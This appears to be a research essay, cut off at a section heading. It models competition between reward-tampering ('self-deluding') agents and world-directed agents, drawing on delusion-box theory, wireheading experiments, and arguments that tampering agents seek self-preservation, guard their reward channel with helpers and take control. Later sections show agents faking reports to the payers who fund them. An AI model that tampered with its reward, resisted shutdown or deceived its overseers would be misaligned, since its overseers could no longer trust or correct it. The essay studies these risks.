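# Modelling competition between self-deluding and world-directed agents

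## The single-agent results and the question they leave open

A self-deluding agent is an artificial agent that supplies its own reward by altering the signals it receives without changing the world they describe. A world-directed agent judges outcomes by its model of the outside world, so it gains nothing from a faked signal. Most formal work on either kind studies a single agent alone in its environment. That work establishes when such an agent will fake its reward, but leaves open whether self-deluding agents could persist in a population where world-directed agents draw on the same limited resources.

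### Agents, reward and horizon

In this literature, an agent is a program that picks an action at each step and receives an observation from its environment in response. For a reinforcement-learning agent, each observation includes a number called the reward, and the agent picks the actions it expects to bring the largest total reward. The designer uses the reward to represent a task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent is programmed only to increase the reward, which becomes a problem when it can do so in some other way.

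A utility function is more general than a reward. It assigns a value, normally between 0 and 1, to the agent's whole history of actions and observations. For a reinforcement learner, the utility is the latest reward, but other agents can calculate utility differently.

The horizon is how far ahead an agent weighs future utility. One common form uses a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the weight of each later step. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever totals 10. With a factor of 0.99, these figures are 0.90 and 100. Another form counts the next *m* steps in full and ignores everything after them.

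Reward tampering means raising the reward signal by interfering with how the reward process produces or reads it. It was earlier called wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats neglected food to press a bar that sent current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function (the program that turns information into reward) from tampering with the information that goes into it. They exclude "gaming", where an agent collects unintended reward from a badly written rule without interfering with the reward process. Usage varies, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) counts wireheading as one type of reward hacking, a broad term for exploiting flaws in a reward. Under either usage, a designer can respond to gaming by writing a better rule, but this does little to stop an agent that controls how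 its reward is measured.

### The delusion box and four agents that meet it

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) introduced the delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs before it receives them. The box sits between the agent and an "inner environment", which is the ordinary world. Each action consists of a program for the box to run and an act on the inner environment. The inner environment responds to the act with an observation, the box applies the program to that observation, and the agent receives only the result. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident that a box exists as their argument requires.

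They then consider four agents, which all choose the action with the highest expected sum of weighted future utility and differ only in their utility and horizon.

The reinforcement learner uses the box. Let *P* be the probability that it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward per step that it expects from honest work if there is a box. By programming the box to output a constant reward of 1, it can count on at least *P* × 1. By leaving the box alone it can expect at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1, a figure that generously grants it perfect reward in any world without a box. The first quantity exceeds the second once

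*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

The threshold is 0.5 if honest work brings nothing, 1/1.5 (about 0.67) if it brings 0.5 per step, and about 0.91 if it brings 0.9. The better an agent already does, the surer of the box it has to be for this argument to apply.

The threshold is an upper limit, though, since Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent will use the box no later than this point. Their calculation assumes the agent earns nothing if it programs a box that doesn't exist. But each action has two parts, so an agent could program the box and continue its honest work in the same step. If this doesn't reduce what it earns from that work, any probability above zero that the box exists is enough. The length of the horizon doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent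 replace every reward with the largest number the programming language safely allows, roughly 10<sup>16</sup>, which is far more than it can earn elsewhere on the grid.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and each step of delay halves that value, so it looks for the shortest route. Suppose two faked observations would satisfy the goal and honest work would take five steps. Ring and Orseau's formula then puts the probability threshold at 2<sup>2−5</sup>, or 0.125, so the agent turns to the box while it still thinks the box is unlikely to exist. The box would lose this advantage if faking took as long as honest work.

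The prediction-seeking agent receives utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It would make errors for a long time in a complicated world, but none with a box that outputs a fixed sequence. It also makes fewer errors learning that some box exists than learning exactly which world lies behind it. Once the agent assigns more than half of its belief to environments with a box, Ring and Orseau expect it to program the box to output a predictable sequence and block out everything else.

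The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, avoids using the box constantly. Its utility is higher the less probable its history was in advance, so in practice it seeks observations that rule out as many candidate worlds as possible. Observations it wrote itself rule out very few, and constant use of the box would stop it from learning about the inner environment.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for stricter work. The argument about the reinforcement learner is a short inequality and is hard to dispute if one accepts the set-up. The arguments about prediction and knowledge rest more on intuitions about how belief is distributed over possible worlds, and the claim about the knowledge-seeker covers only an idealised version that already knows its environment.

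The reinforcement learner has to overwrite only the reward, which is one component of its observation, so it can still see the world and reason about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world. For competition between agents, this difference matters more than Ring and Orseau's verdicts. Their first analysis makes every agent immortal, with nothing to lose by using the box. When they later let the environment destroy an agent's code, the reinforcement learner comes to act like an agent whose only task is to survive.

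### Agents that judge by the world

The knowledge-seeking agent is a poor model of a world-directed rival, because few designers want an agent whose only goal is to learn. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a more useful candidate. Its agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. The agent therefore uses its observations only as evidence about what it values.

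Hibbard's first example has an environment with three on-off variables, two of which the agent can observe. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it must infer from the other two. The variables follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent also has a delusion box, a switch that overwrites both observations with values it chooses. Flipping the switch gains the agent no utility, because utility depends on the third variable. It also hides the real observations, so the agent's estimates get worse as breaks in the pattern accumulate. An agent reduced to guessing would score 0.5. Hibbard proves that the agent in this example does not flip the switch.

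Hibbard acknowledges several limits. His demonstration is by example and does not cover a broad class of agents. The designer must describe the valued thing in advance, in terms that will match something in a model the agent has yet to learn. And in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it has no reason to value continuing to do so. The later note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) adds that the approach needs an accurate model of the environment. He thinks an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways before wireheading becomes a problem, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

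*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the contrast more generally. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, whereas for an agent whose utility is the observed reward, the best possible outcome is a delusion that fixes the reward at 1. An agent that is still learning what its utility function should be could also wirehead indirectly, by shifting the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

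There is a further way to cheat, which Hibbard's first example does not test. An agent could leave its observations alone and rewrite its own utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate the danger with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By submitting a certain command in place of a move, it can set its utility to 1 for every position on the board. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and they distinguish these cases:

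- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It rewrites the function to return 1 always, and with discount factor γ this earns the maximum possible total, 1/(1 − γ).
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current function but fails to foresee that a rewrite will change its later actions. It is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
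- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its current function and does foresee the change. The chess program would see that its successor would stop trying to win, and that this is bad by the standard it holds now. It declines.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version the realistic agent turns itself into will still act optimally by the original utility function. Unlike Ring and Orseau's arguments, this result has a full proof. However, it does not cover the delusion box, because it concerns changes to the utility function and leaves the inputs unprotected. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess program might still tamper with the board display to show a win.

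A fully world-directed agent must therefore both compute utility from a model of the world, as Hibbard proposes, and judge any change to itself by the utility function it has before the change. Brian Tomasik (2014) informally draws a similar distinction in an essay on wireheading, suggesting that the difference depends on whether an agent evaluates utility after an action or before it.

### The claim that selection removes wireheads

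If reinforcement learners fake their reward and world-directed agents do not, it seems natural to expect that the first group will die out. Tomasik calls wireheading "evolutionarily maladaptive". Reward signals evolved because they steered organisms towards food, mates and safety. An animal that can fake the signal stops pursuing those things, and a drug addict who cares more about the next dose than about food or sex is less likely to have children. Tomasik also reports that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, asked in conversation whether AIs were likely to wirehead, replied that those that did not would be the ones to survive.

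Tomasik calls his argument speculative, and he does not know whether wireheading is rare because selection removes it or because few agents would do it in the first place. Many organisms cannot work out how to fake their rewards, and cleverer ones may see that faking would defeat what they currently value. He also notes that, in the drug example, selection favours organisms that find a drug unrewarding only if the drug is common enough in their surroundings.

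In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual society of intelligent programs that compete for computing power. Programs that aim to acquire it will tend to get more of it and spread, while the others perish. Whatever resources exist will soon become scarce, and evolutionary or economic forces will "breed" agents that seek as much as they can get. Hutter also asks whether a pure reward maximiser would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He answers that it likely would not, because if it did, it would die and its long-term reward would be small.

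These two arguments are separate. Hutter's point about breeding concerns a process that acts on a population and needs no foresight from anyone, whereas his point about drugs relies on prudence within a single agent, which works only if tampering is fatal and the agent looks far enough ahead to care. A prudent reward maximiser is still not a world-directed agent, because it would tamper if it found a safe way to do so. Ring and Orseau's learner is well placed to look for one, since it can still observe the world and reason about it. Hutter offers his answer about drugs as a plausible guess, and writes that most questions of this type remain open.

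Tomasik's argument about resources also implies that selection does not favour all world-directed agents. The winners in his virtual society are agents whose goal is resources, whereas an agent that cares about diamonds, art or the welfare of its neighbours will spend resources on them. Tomasik sees the same problem in human society, where films, junk food and sex with birth control satisfy people without adding to their survival or power. Many human values are therefore maladaptive compared with those of a hypothetical competitor species that lacked them, a point he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay "The Future of Human Evolution". Suppose that a world-directed agent earns 10 units and spends 4 on the things it cares about, leaving 6 for copying itself. A self-deluding agent that earns only 7 units but spends half a unit on running its box has 6.5 left, so it spreads faster,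 although it does less in the world.

### What the claim assumes

That example depends on fitness, the expected number of copies or successors an agent leaves. Fitness is distinct from reward, and an agent can have the maximum of one and none of the other. The selection claim holds only if tampering lowers fitness relative to the rivals actually present. This is plausible for the drug addict, but not every false inner state lowers fitness. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes simulated agents that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The agents inherit an internal picture of the game's payoffs, and that picture can be wrong. In a friendly environment, where the benefit of cooperating was 13/3 times the cost, no agent evolved the correct picture, and most evolved errors that led them to cooperate. Misperceiving a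 payoff is different from faking a reward, but the result shows that a deluded agent is not necessarily less fit.

Fitness also depends on who or what does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine* points out that people direct much of the selection of AI systems and can select for traits such as docility. It is therefore unclear whether even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems. The argument for selfishness becomes stronger again if AI systems come to reproduce without human supervision. The effect of selection on wireheading is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the people who choose which systems to copy can tell faked results from real ones.

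The claim also depends on inheritance, because selection can remove a tendency to tamper only if new agents get that tendency, or its absence, from earlier ones. If every new agent starts as the same reinforcement learner and discovers the box for itself, the failure of one generation doesn't make the next any less likely to tamper.

Finally, whether self-deluding agents survive depends on scarcity. Suppose that they multiply by 1.1 per step and world-directed agents by 1.2, from equal starting numbers and with unlimited room. After fifty steps the self-deluding agents make up only about 1.3% of the population, but their number has grown 117-fold. In a world of fixed size, the same 1.3% would be close to extinction. The claim that wireheads "do not survive" therefore holds only if the world is fixed in size, or nearly so.

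A search of the literature found no published model that puts delusion-box agents and world-directed agents into one evolving population and works out what happens. This may be because of the question researchers have been asking. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), exploiting the reward channel is the optimal or dominant choice in most earlier work, and the open question there is whether an agent finds the exploit. That question doesn't cover what happens to the agent afterwards, among others that need the same energy or computing power.

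*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) is the closest related work. It simulates agents that inherit mutated reward functions from their parents, learn during their lifetimes, and die of hunger or old age. The simulation has births, deaths, energy and inheritance, which are most of what is needed to model selection. However, it examines which rewards evolve under which conditions and does not address agents tampering with those rewards.

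## Specifying what a self-deluding agent still does, and over what horizon

A modeller who puts self-deluding agents into a population must first decide what they do once their reward is secure. An agent that stops acting is easy to displace, but one that still gathers resources and defends itself may be as hard to displace as any world-directed rival. Much of this difference can be expressed as a single number, retained output, which is the outside work a self-deluding agent still does as a share of what a world-directed agent does in the same position. At 0 the agent does no outside work, and at 1 it does as much as the world-directed agent.

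### Passive, blinded and guarding agents

Self-deluding agents differ in whether they still act and whether they still see the world:

- A *passive* agent stops acting once it has its reward. Its retained output is 0.
- A *blinded* agent still acts, but it sees only observations that it wrote itself, so it can't respond to events.
- A *guarding* agent fakes its reward and leaves its other observations alone. It sees the world and acts on it to protect its box.

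People who expect selection to remove wireheads usually picture the passive type, like the drug addict in Tomasik's argument. Ring and Orseau's agents behave differently. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are the blinded type, while their reinforcement learner can guard. Ring and Orseau think human drug users are more like the blinded agents.

How much a blinded agent can still do depends on how quickly its knowledge goes out of date. Suppose it makes a perfect plan just before it blinds itself, and each later step brings a 1% chance of a change in the world that ruins the plan. The chance that the plan still works after *t* steps is 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>, which is about 61% after 50 steps, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. Retained output therefore falls from near 1 towards 0. If the agent switched off the box once every 50 steps to repair its plan, its retained output would average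 about 0.79. With a 10% chance of a ruinous change per step, the same routine would give about 0.20. A blinded agent could therefore be a serious competitor in a stable world, but not in one that changes quickly.

A guarding agent can have almost any retained output, depending on how much protection its box needs. Its work has a different purpose from a world-directed agent's, but a model of competition should still count that work as output if it brings in resources or keeps the agent in existence. For example, an agent that earns money to pay for its own servers does much of what a world-directed agent does to stay in operation, even if its designer gets nothing out of it. Retained output could even exceed 1 if a guarding agent gathers resources that a world-directed rival would leave alone.

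### What changes when the agent can die

The formal case for the guarding type comes from the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, where agents are mortal. The agent's program sits inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, and an outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever program is stored there. Each action includes a proposed next version of the agent's program, and the environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run next. The agent dies, in this sense, when a program that no longer pursues its utility replaces it.

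Ring and Orseau then introduce a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 at each step if its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. It has no other task. According to their Statement 6, the optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent, under these conditions:

- Only two programs can run. One is the original learner, and the other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.
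- The agent still receives the inner environment's true output, including the true reward, alongside the faked reward.
- The agent is optimal and already knows its environment, so it has nothing left to learn.

While the original program runs, an optimal agent makes the box output 1, because any lower reward would be worse. Once the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. The learner's reward is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's utility is 1. Since the two agents also have the same horizon, they rank all plans the same way.

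The designer's task doesn't affect that ranking, so the learner will do the task only if this helps it survive, for example because the designer deletes agents that stop working. Its retained output could then be high, and an observer might see little difference between it and a world-directed agent. Without the threat of deletion, the same agent might do no useful work.

The equivalence would break if the box continued to output 1 after the environment had replaced the agent's program, because the original agent would still value that future reward and have reason to protect the box instead of itself. Partial damage would also break the equivalence, because an agent that could lose some of its abilities and still receive full reward would protect them only as far as they helped to keep the reward coming. Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will behave much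 like the optimal one and become identical to it in the limit, but they do not prove this.

A survival agent may also be a timid competitor. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it will not find out if the danger has disappeared. An equally cautious guarding agent could miss resources that a bolder rival would find.

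The blinded types have a harder time because they can't collect their faked utility and watch for danger at once. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes for a mortal goal-seeking agent. It may pursue its goal in the inner environment and leave the box alone, or it may first find a safe state in which it can use the box for long enough. They add that it could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment. In a population, these methods are very different, because an agent that hides leaves its neighbours alone, one that eliminates threats may eliminate its neighbours, and one that negotiates has to offer them something.

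The prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to live longer, but gathering it means making prediction errors, which lower its utility. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and think the agent will probably still find the delusion box appealing. If so, blinded agents of this type would be in more danger than guarding agents with the same abilities.

Agents that don't delude themselves can also have reason to protect themselves. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has to keep its program intact to learn anything, but it is not equivalent to a survival agent, because staying intact is not enough to give it utility. A world-directed agent with a long-term aim would be in a similar position. A selection model should therefore let both sides spend effort on defence. The self-deluding agent may have an advantage because it has no external project competing for that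 effort.

### From self-protection to control

Statement 6 leaves open how far a tampering agent would go to protect itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that such an agent, if sufficiently advanced and planning over the long term, would take control away from people and cause everyone to die. Their agent has to learn what its reward depends on. Its experience fits two hypotheses, that reward depends on the state of the world, as the designer intends, or that it depends on the physical channel that delivers it, such as a cell in a computer's memory. The agent can test which is true by interfering with the channel. If the reward follows the channel, the agent has reason to seize the channel and keep control of it.

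Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent generates hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them.
3. It is not strongly biased in advance against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical channel.
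4. Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are possible, and they cost little whichever hypothesis is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

Cohen accepts that some agents will not meet these assumptions. An agent that has only seen chess boards might be heavily biased towards the view that its reward comes from winning at chess, because a world consisting of a chess board is much simpler to describe than one containing a computer that simulates the board. He expects this exception to matter less for agents that work in the real economy, since they have to model the real world anyway.

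Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on the agent's horizon. A ten-step experiment takes up a tiny fraction of the future considered by an agent that looks a million steps ahead, but half of it for an agent that looks only twenty steps ahead. Cohen therefore names short-sightedness as a straightforward way to cast doubt on this assumption. For very advanced agents whose builders make no attempt to avoid these assumptions, he gives a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30% of them, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. He deliberately set these odds on the optimistic side, and they are his own judgements, not based on experiments.

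An agent could also escape the argument by being cautious, which would violate the second assumption. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a reinforcement learner that keeps a set of possible models of the world, large enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It picks the policy with the best expected reward in the worst of these models, and sometimes lets a mentor act for it. They prove that, given an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never itself cause an unprecedented event. If tampering with the reward channel has never happened before and falls within the class of events covered, such an agent would probably not do it. Its results would still eventually match or exceed the mentor's. The ideal version is impractical to compute, but it shows that an agent can stay out of the box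 without being world-directed, so a selection model with only two types would omit this kind of agent.

The sixth assumption fits a contest between a very advanced agent and people better than one between AI systems. In a mixed population, the self-deluding agent's rivals may be just as capable as it is. The assumption then no longer determines who wins, and the outcome depends on the resources each side can commit to the contest. The argument gives good reason to expect a capable tampering agent to seek control, but it does not show that the agent will gain control over equally capable rivals.

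Cohen also argues that an agent with an off-switch could set up a "helper agent" to secure its reward channel. The helper would keep guarding the channel even after people had turned off the original agent. This complicates the three types, because an observer who looked only at the original would classify it as passive. A model should therefore treat an agent and the helpers that protect its box as one unit, and add up their output.

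Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, similarly conclude that an AI in control of its own reward would have an incentive to preserve itself and to acquire power and resources, so that the maximum reward continues. They call self-preservation combined with tampering the optimal way to maximise reward, "if feasible". This goes beyond Hutter's guess about drugs, which covered only tampering that kills the agent. However, they cite the 2022 paper for the claim, and Cohen is an author of both, so this is not independent confirmation. They also suggest limiting an AI to a short planning horizon as one way to make it less dangerous.

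### How far ahead the agent looks

The horizon can determine whether an agent protects itself. For example, suppose a blinded agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while alive, and has a 10% chance of dying per step. It could instead leave the box for five steps to build a shelter, and would be safe but receive no reward during that time. Back in the box, its chance of dying would be only 1% per step.

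Let *g* be the agent's discount factor. If the agent stays in the box, the reward *t* steps from now has a weight of *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, and the agent has a 0.9<sup>*t*</sup> chance of being alive to receive it. Adding up all future steps gives

1 + 0.9*g* + (0.9*g*)<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − 0.9*g*).

If the agent builds the shelter first, it receives nothing for five steps, and everything after that counts for *g*<sup>5</sup> as much. The value of this plan is

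*g*<sup>5</sup>/(1 − 0.99*g*).

At *g* = 0.5, staying is worth 1.82 and building the shelter only 0.06, so the agent stays. At *g* = 0.99, staying is worth 9.2 and building the shelter 47.8, so it builds. The preference switches near *g* = 0.90. Since the danger and the opportunity are the same in each case, whether the agent protects itself depends only on how much it values the future.

Danger also makes an agent discount the future, as impatience does. An agent with *g* = 0.99 and a 10% chance of dying per step discounts each further step in the box by a factor of 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, as an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.89 would. The shelter is valuable partly because, by reducing the danger, it makes the distant future worth planning for.

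The result is similar if the agent counts a fixed number of steps in full and ignores the rest. With a window of 12 steps, staying is worth 7.2 and building the shelter is worth 6.8. With 13 steps, the values are 7.5 and 7.7, so the agent builds.

The switching point also depends on what the shelter costs, as these variations on the example show:

| Steps outside | Reward per step outside | Chance of dying per step outside | Agent builds the shelter if *g* is above |
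|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0% or 10% | 0 |

Greater danger outside the box can deter even a patient agent. If the chance of dying were 30% at each of the five steps, the shelter would be worth 8.0 at *g* = 0.99, less than the 9.2 from staying.

The last row of the table describes the guarding agent, which can run its box while it works outside and so gives up no reward. At *g* = 0.5, building the shelter is worth 2.00 to this agent, compared with 1.82 for staying. Any discount factor above 0 favours protection, provided the work outside is no more dangerous than staying put. The agent also has no natural point at which to stop adding protection, because it benefits from each further reduction in its risk of death, however small.

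A short horizon is therefore a much better safeguard against blinded agents than against guarding ones. Most agents will fall between the two, because protecting the box and running it are likely to use the same computing power. The half-reward case, where the switch comes at about 0.83, may be more realistic than either extreme.

The example shows whether the agent leaves the box, but not how much it works over its lifetime. If the shelter lasts forever, the agent works for five steps and never again, so its retained output falls towards 0. If the shelter wears out after 45 steps in the box, the agent must spend 5 steps in every 50 outside, so its retained output is 0.10 relative to a world-directed agent that works at every step. If the shelter wears out after 15 steps, retained output is 0.25. A modeller can therefore derive retained output from how long protection takes to build and how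 long it lasts, at least for an agent patient enough to maintain it. Patience may also vary between agents, in which case selection can act on it too.

### How real learners compare with optimal ones

The agents discussed so far all choose optimally for reward. Critics of Cohen's argument object that a trained system may earn a great deal of reward without aiming for it. A chess program could play at a superhuman level by trying to win, without trying to increase the number that records its wins. It might never look for a delusion box.

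Cohen replies that this works for chess but not in general. Suppose a system has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and do that, which amounts to optimising reward deliberately. He thinks such a system would find this strategy effective elsewhere too. Critics also point out that most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. Cohen answers that many human desires are innate and not learned from reward, so people are poor evidence about pure reinforcement learners. His reply is more convincing for systems that keep learning while in use. He accepts that an agent that has stopped learning can't experiment with its reward channel.

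Experiments raise a different problem because a learner may fail to find even the best way to cheat. *Satisfied, Not Solving* tested this in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Its author, Chase Metoyer, added a second source of reward modelled on needs such as hunger. The agent's needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors grew over time, and it received reward for relieving them. In some runs, it also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. This action is a limited delusion box because it changes the needs that the reward depends on but leaves the agent's view of the grid intact.

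The agent can earn at most 0.75 from relief over an episode, however often it presses the reset. Each need starts at 0.5, the total drive is the sum of the squared needs, or 0.75, and the reward for relief at each step equals the fall in that total. The agent earns more if it also reaches the goal. On 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route that used the reset once or twice, solved the task and scored at least 1.46, so the optimal agent would tamper and still complete the task.

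Metoyer trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method. With the reset available, only 2 of 80 training runs solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, the figures were 0 of 20 with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. The discount factor was 0.99 and the shortest solution typically took 17 steps, so a short horizon can't explain the failure.

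Some agents favoured the reset early in training but did not become addicted to it. A tenth of the way through training, the median run spent 25% of its steps on the reset in one setting and 71% in another, compared with the 14% expected from random choice. By the end, the agents' choices were close to random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than a random agent would have. They usually got the key (in 73% to 92% of episodes, depending on the setting) but seldom got through the door (14% to 17%). Most runs reached the goal by chance early on but never learned to repeat it. Metoyer suggests that random pressing already relieved the needs so well that the rare reward for reaching the goal had little influence on learning, but he did not test this explanation.

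For a selection model, these agents fit none of the three types well. They still saw the grid and moved around, but achieved almost nothing. Optimal-agent theory predicts a retained output near 1 for them, but the actual figure was close to 0. A modeller who relies on the theory can therefore err in either direction. It predicts competent guards where training may produce aimless agents, which are much easier to displace.

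A small price on tampering changed the result. In one of the DoorKey settings, Metoyer charged the agent for each press of the reset. Dividing the average success rate during training by the rate without a reset action gives a rough estimate of retained output:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Average success during training | Estimated retained output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.042 | 0.05 |
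| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.147 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.601 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.816 | 0.91 |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | 0.901 | 1 |

The averages include the time the agents spent learning, so they understate what the agents could do at the end. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs solved the task, although in 7 of them the agent still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average. Metoyer had predicted before the runs that about 3 of 20 would succeed. The results changed abruptly between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, and he tested none in between. If running a real delusion box uses energy or computing power, it might carry a penalty without anyone imposing one, and agents with access to a box might then remain more productive than the zero-penalty runs suggest.

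The experiment is a limited guide to competition. It covers two simple tasks and one learning method with almost fixed settings. Metoyer notes that he did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which may matter a great deal because the trained agents still act almost at random. Nothing in the grid could kill the agents, so they had no reason to guard anything.

Animals provide a case in which neglecting the outside world does harm the agent. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965), hungry rats could press bars for food or for electrical stimulation of the brain, and some chose the stimulation. The rats could see and reach the food. An optimal survival agent would have eaten first, because starving would also end the stimulation. The experiment doesn't show whether the rats discounted the future heavily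 or could not foresee the consequences. Either way, an agent can fail to protect its source of reward even when it is able to.

More capable agents may behave less like the rats. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer in their evaluation worked. This shows that agents can do a great deal of outside work to reach a score, but it is little evidence of how much they would do once the score was secure.

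## Specifying what earns an agent its resources

A self-deluding agent's outside work helps it compete only if it brings in energy, computing time, money or copies of itself. A selection model therefore needs a resource coupling, a rule that links what an agent does or reports to the resources it receives. Tomasik and Hutter both expect wireheads to lose out, and both assume that resources go to the agents that act to get them. That is true of food in the wild, but not of every way an AI system might be run.

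### Reward and income

Reward guides an agent's choices, whereas income keeps its program running. For animals the two usually go together, because eating brings both pleasure and calories. An artificial agent can easily have one without the other. An agent that runs on a rented server and sets its own reward to 1 still has to pay the rent, and an owner could keep an agent running for years while its reward stays at 0.

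Formal work on delusion boxes can ignore this difference because its agents don't need resources to keep running. Even Ring and Orseau's mortal agents die only when the environment overwrites their program, never from lack of resources. Once agents share limited resources, the modeller has to specify who or what supplies those resources and what earns an agent its share.

Suppose a payer offers up to 10 units per step for perfect results, and that a world-directed agent working full-time produces results worth 8. Staying in operation costs any agent 2 units, and full-time work costs another 3, so the world-directed agent spends 5. A self-deluding agent with a retained output of 0.25 produces results worth 2. It spends 2 units on staying in operation, 0.75 on work and 0.25 on its box, or 3 in total. What each agent has left for copying itself depends on how the payer pays:

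| Payment rule | World-directed agent's income | Left over | Self-deluding agent's income | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By result | 8 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| By report | 8 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Allowance of 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Under *payment by result*, an agent's resources depend on its real effects in the world, as when it generates its own electricity. The world-directed agent gains because it does more. This is the only one of the three rules under which self-deluding agents run out of resources, and they do so only if they do little enough work. With these costs, a self-deluding agent breaks even at a retained output of 0.45. A guarding agent at 0.8 would have 1.75 units left over per step, so it would survive, but the world-directed agent would have 3 units left over and could multiply faster.

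*Payment by report* means that an agent's resources depend on a signal it can tamper with, such as a test score or an invoice. The self-deluding agent in the table reports perfect results, so it receives more than its honest rival and avoids most of the effort of working.

An agent receives an *allowance* whatever it does, like a fixed quota of computing time. The self-deluding agent does better under an allowance because it uses less. If the allowance were only 4 units, the self-deluding agent would still gain 1 unit per step, but the world-directed agent would lose 1 by working full-time and would have to work less to survive. A very large allowance could make such differences unimportant, much as abundant food stopped rewards from evolving in the simulations of *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*.

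Many real arrangements would combine rules, such as a fixed quota plus a bonus for reported results. A modeller can represent them by giving each rule a share of total income. World-directed agents win only if a large enough share is tied to results, and that threshold depends on retained output and the model's other assumptions.

### Private tampering and tampering that reaches the payer

The table assumes that the self-deluding agent's tampering also changes what the payer sees. Ring and Orseau's delusion box alters only what the agent receives, so a payer with its own measuring instrument would still record results worth 2 and pay 2. The agent would lose 1 unit per step, just as it does under payment by result. The box would earn the agent nothing extra, and the agent has to pay for it.

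Tampering with a signal gains an agent resources when whoever allocates them relies on that signal. This can easily happen in machine learning, because a developer may use the same score to train a system and to decide which version to keep. An agent that overwrites the score then raises both its reward and its chance of being copied.

An agent can also deceive the payer without deceiving itself. A world-directed agent need not be honest, and it may file a false report to get resources for its project. In the example, a world-directed agent that claims perfect results but still works full-time has 5 units left over, compared with 3 if it were honest and 7 for the self-deluding agent. Payment by report therefore favours agents that tamper with the payer's measure, especially those that do the least real work. Self-delusion is useful under this rule mainly because it removes the agent's reason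 to work.

### When the agent grades itself

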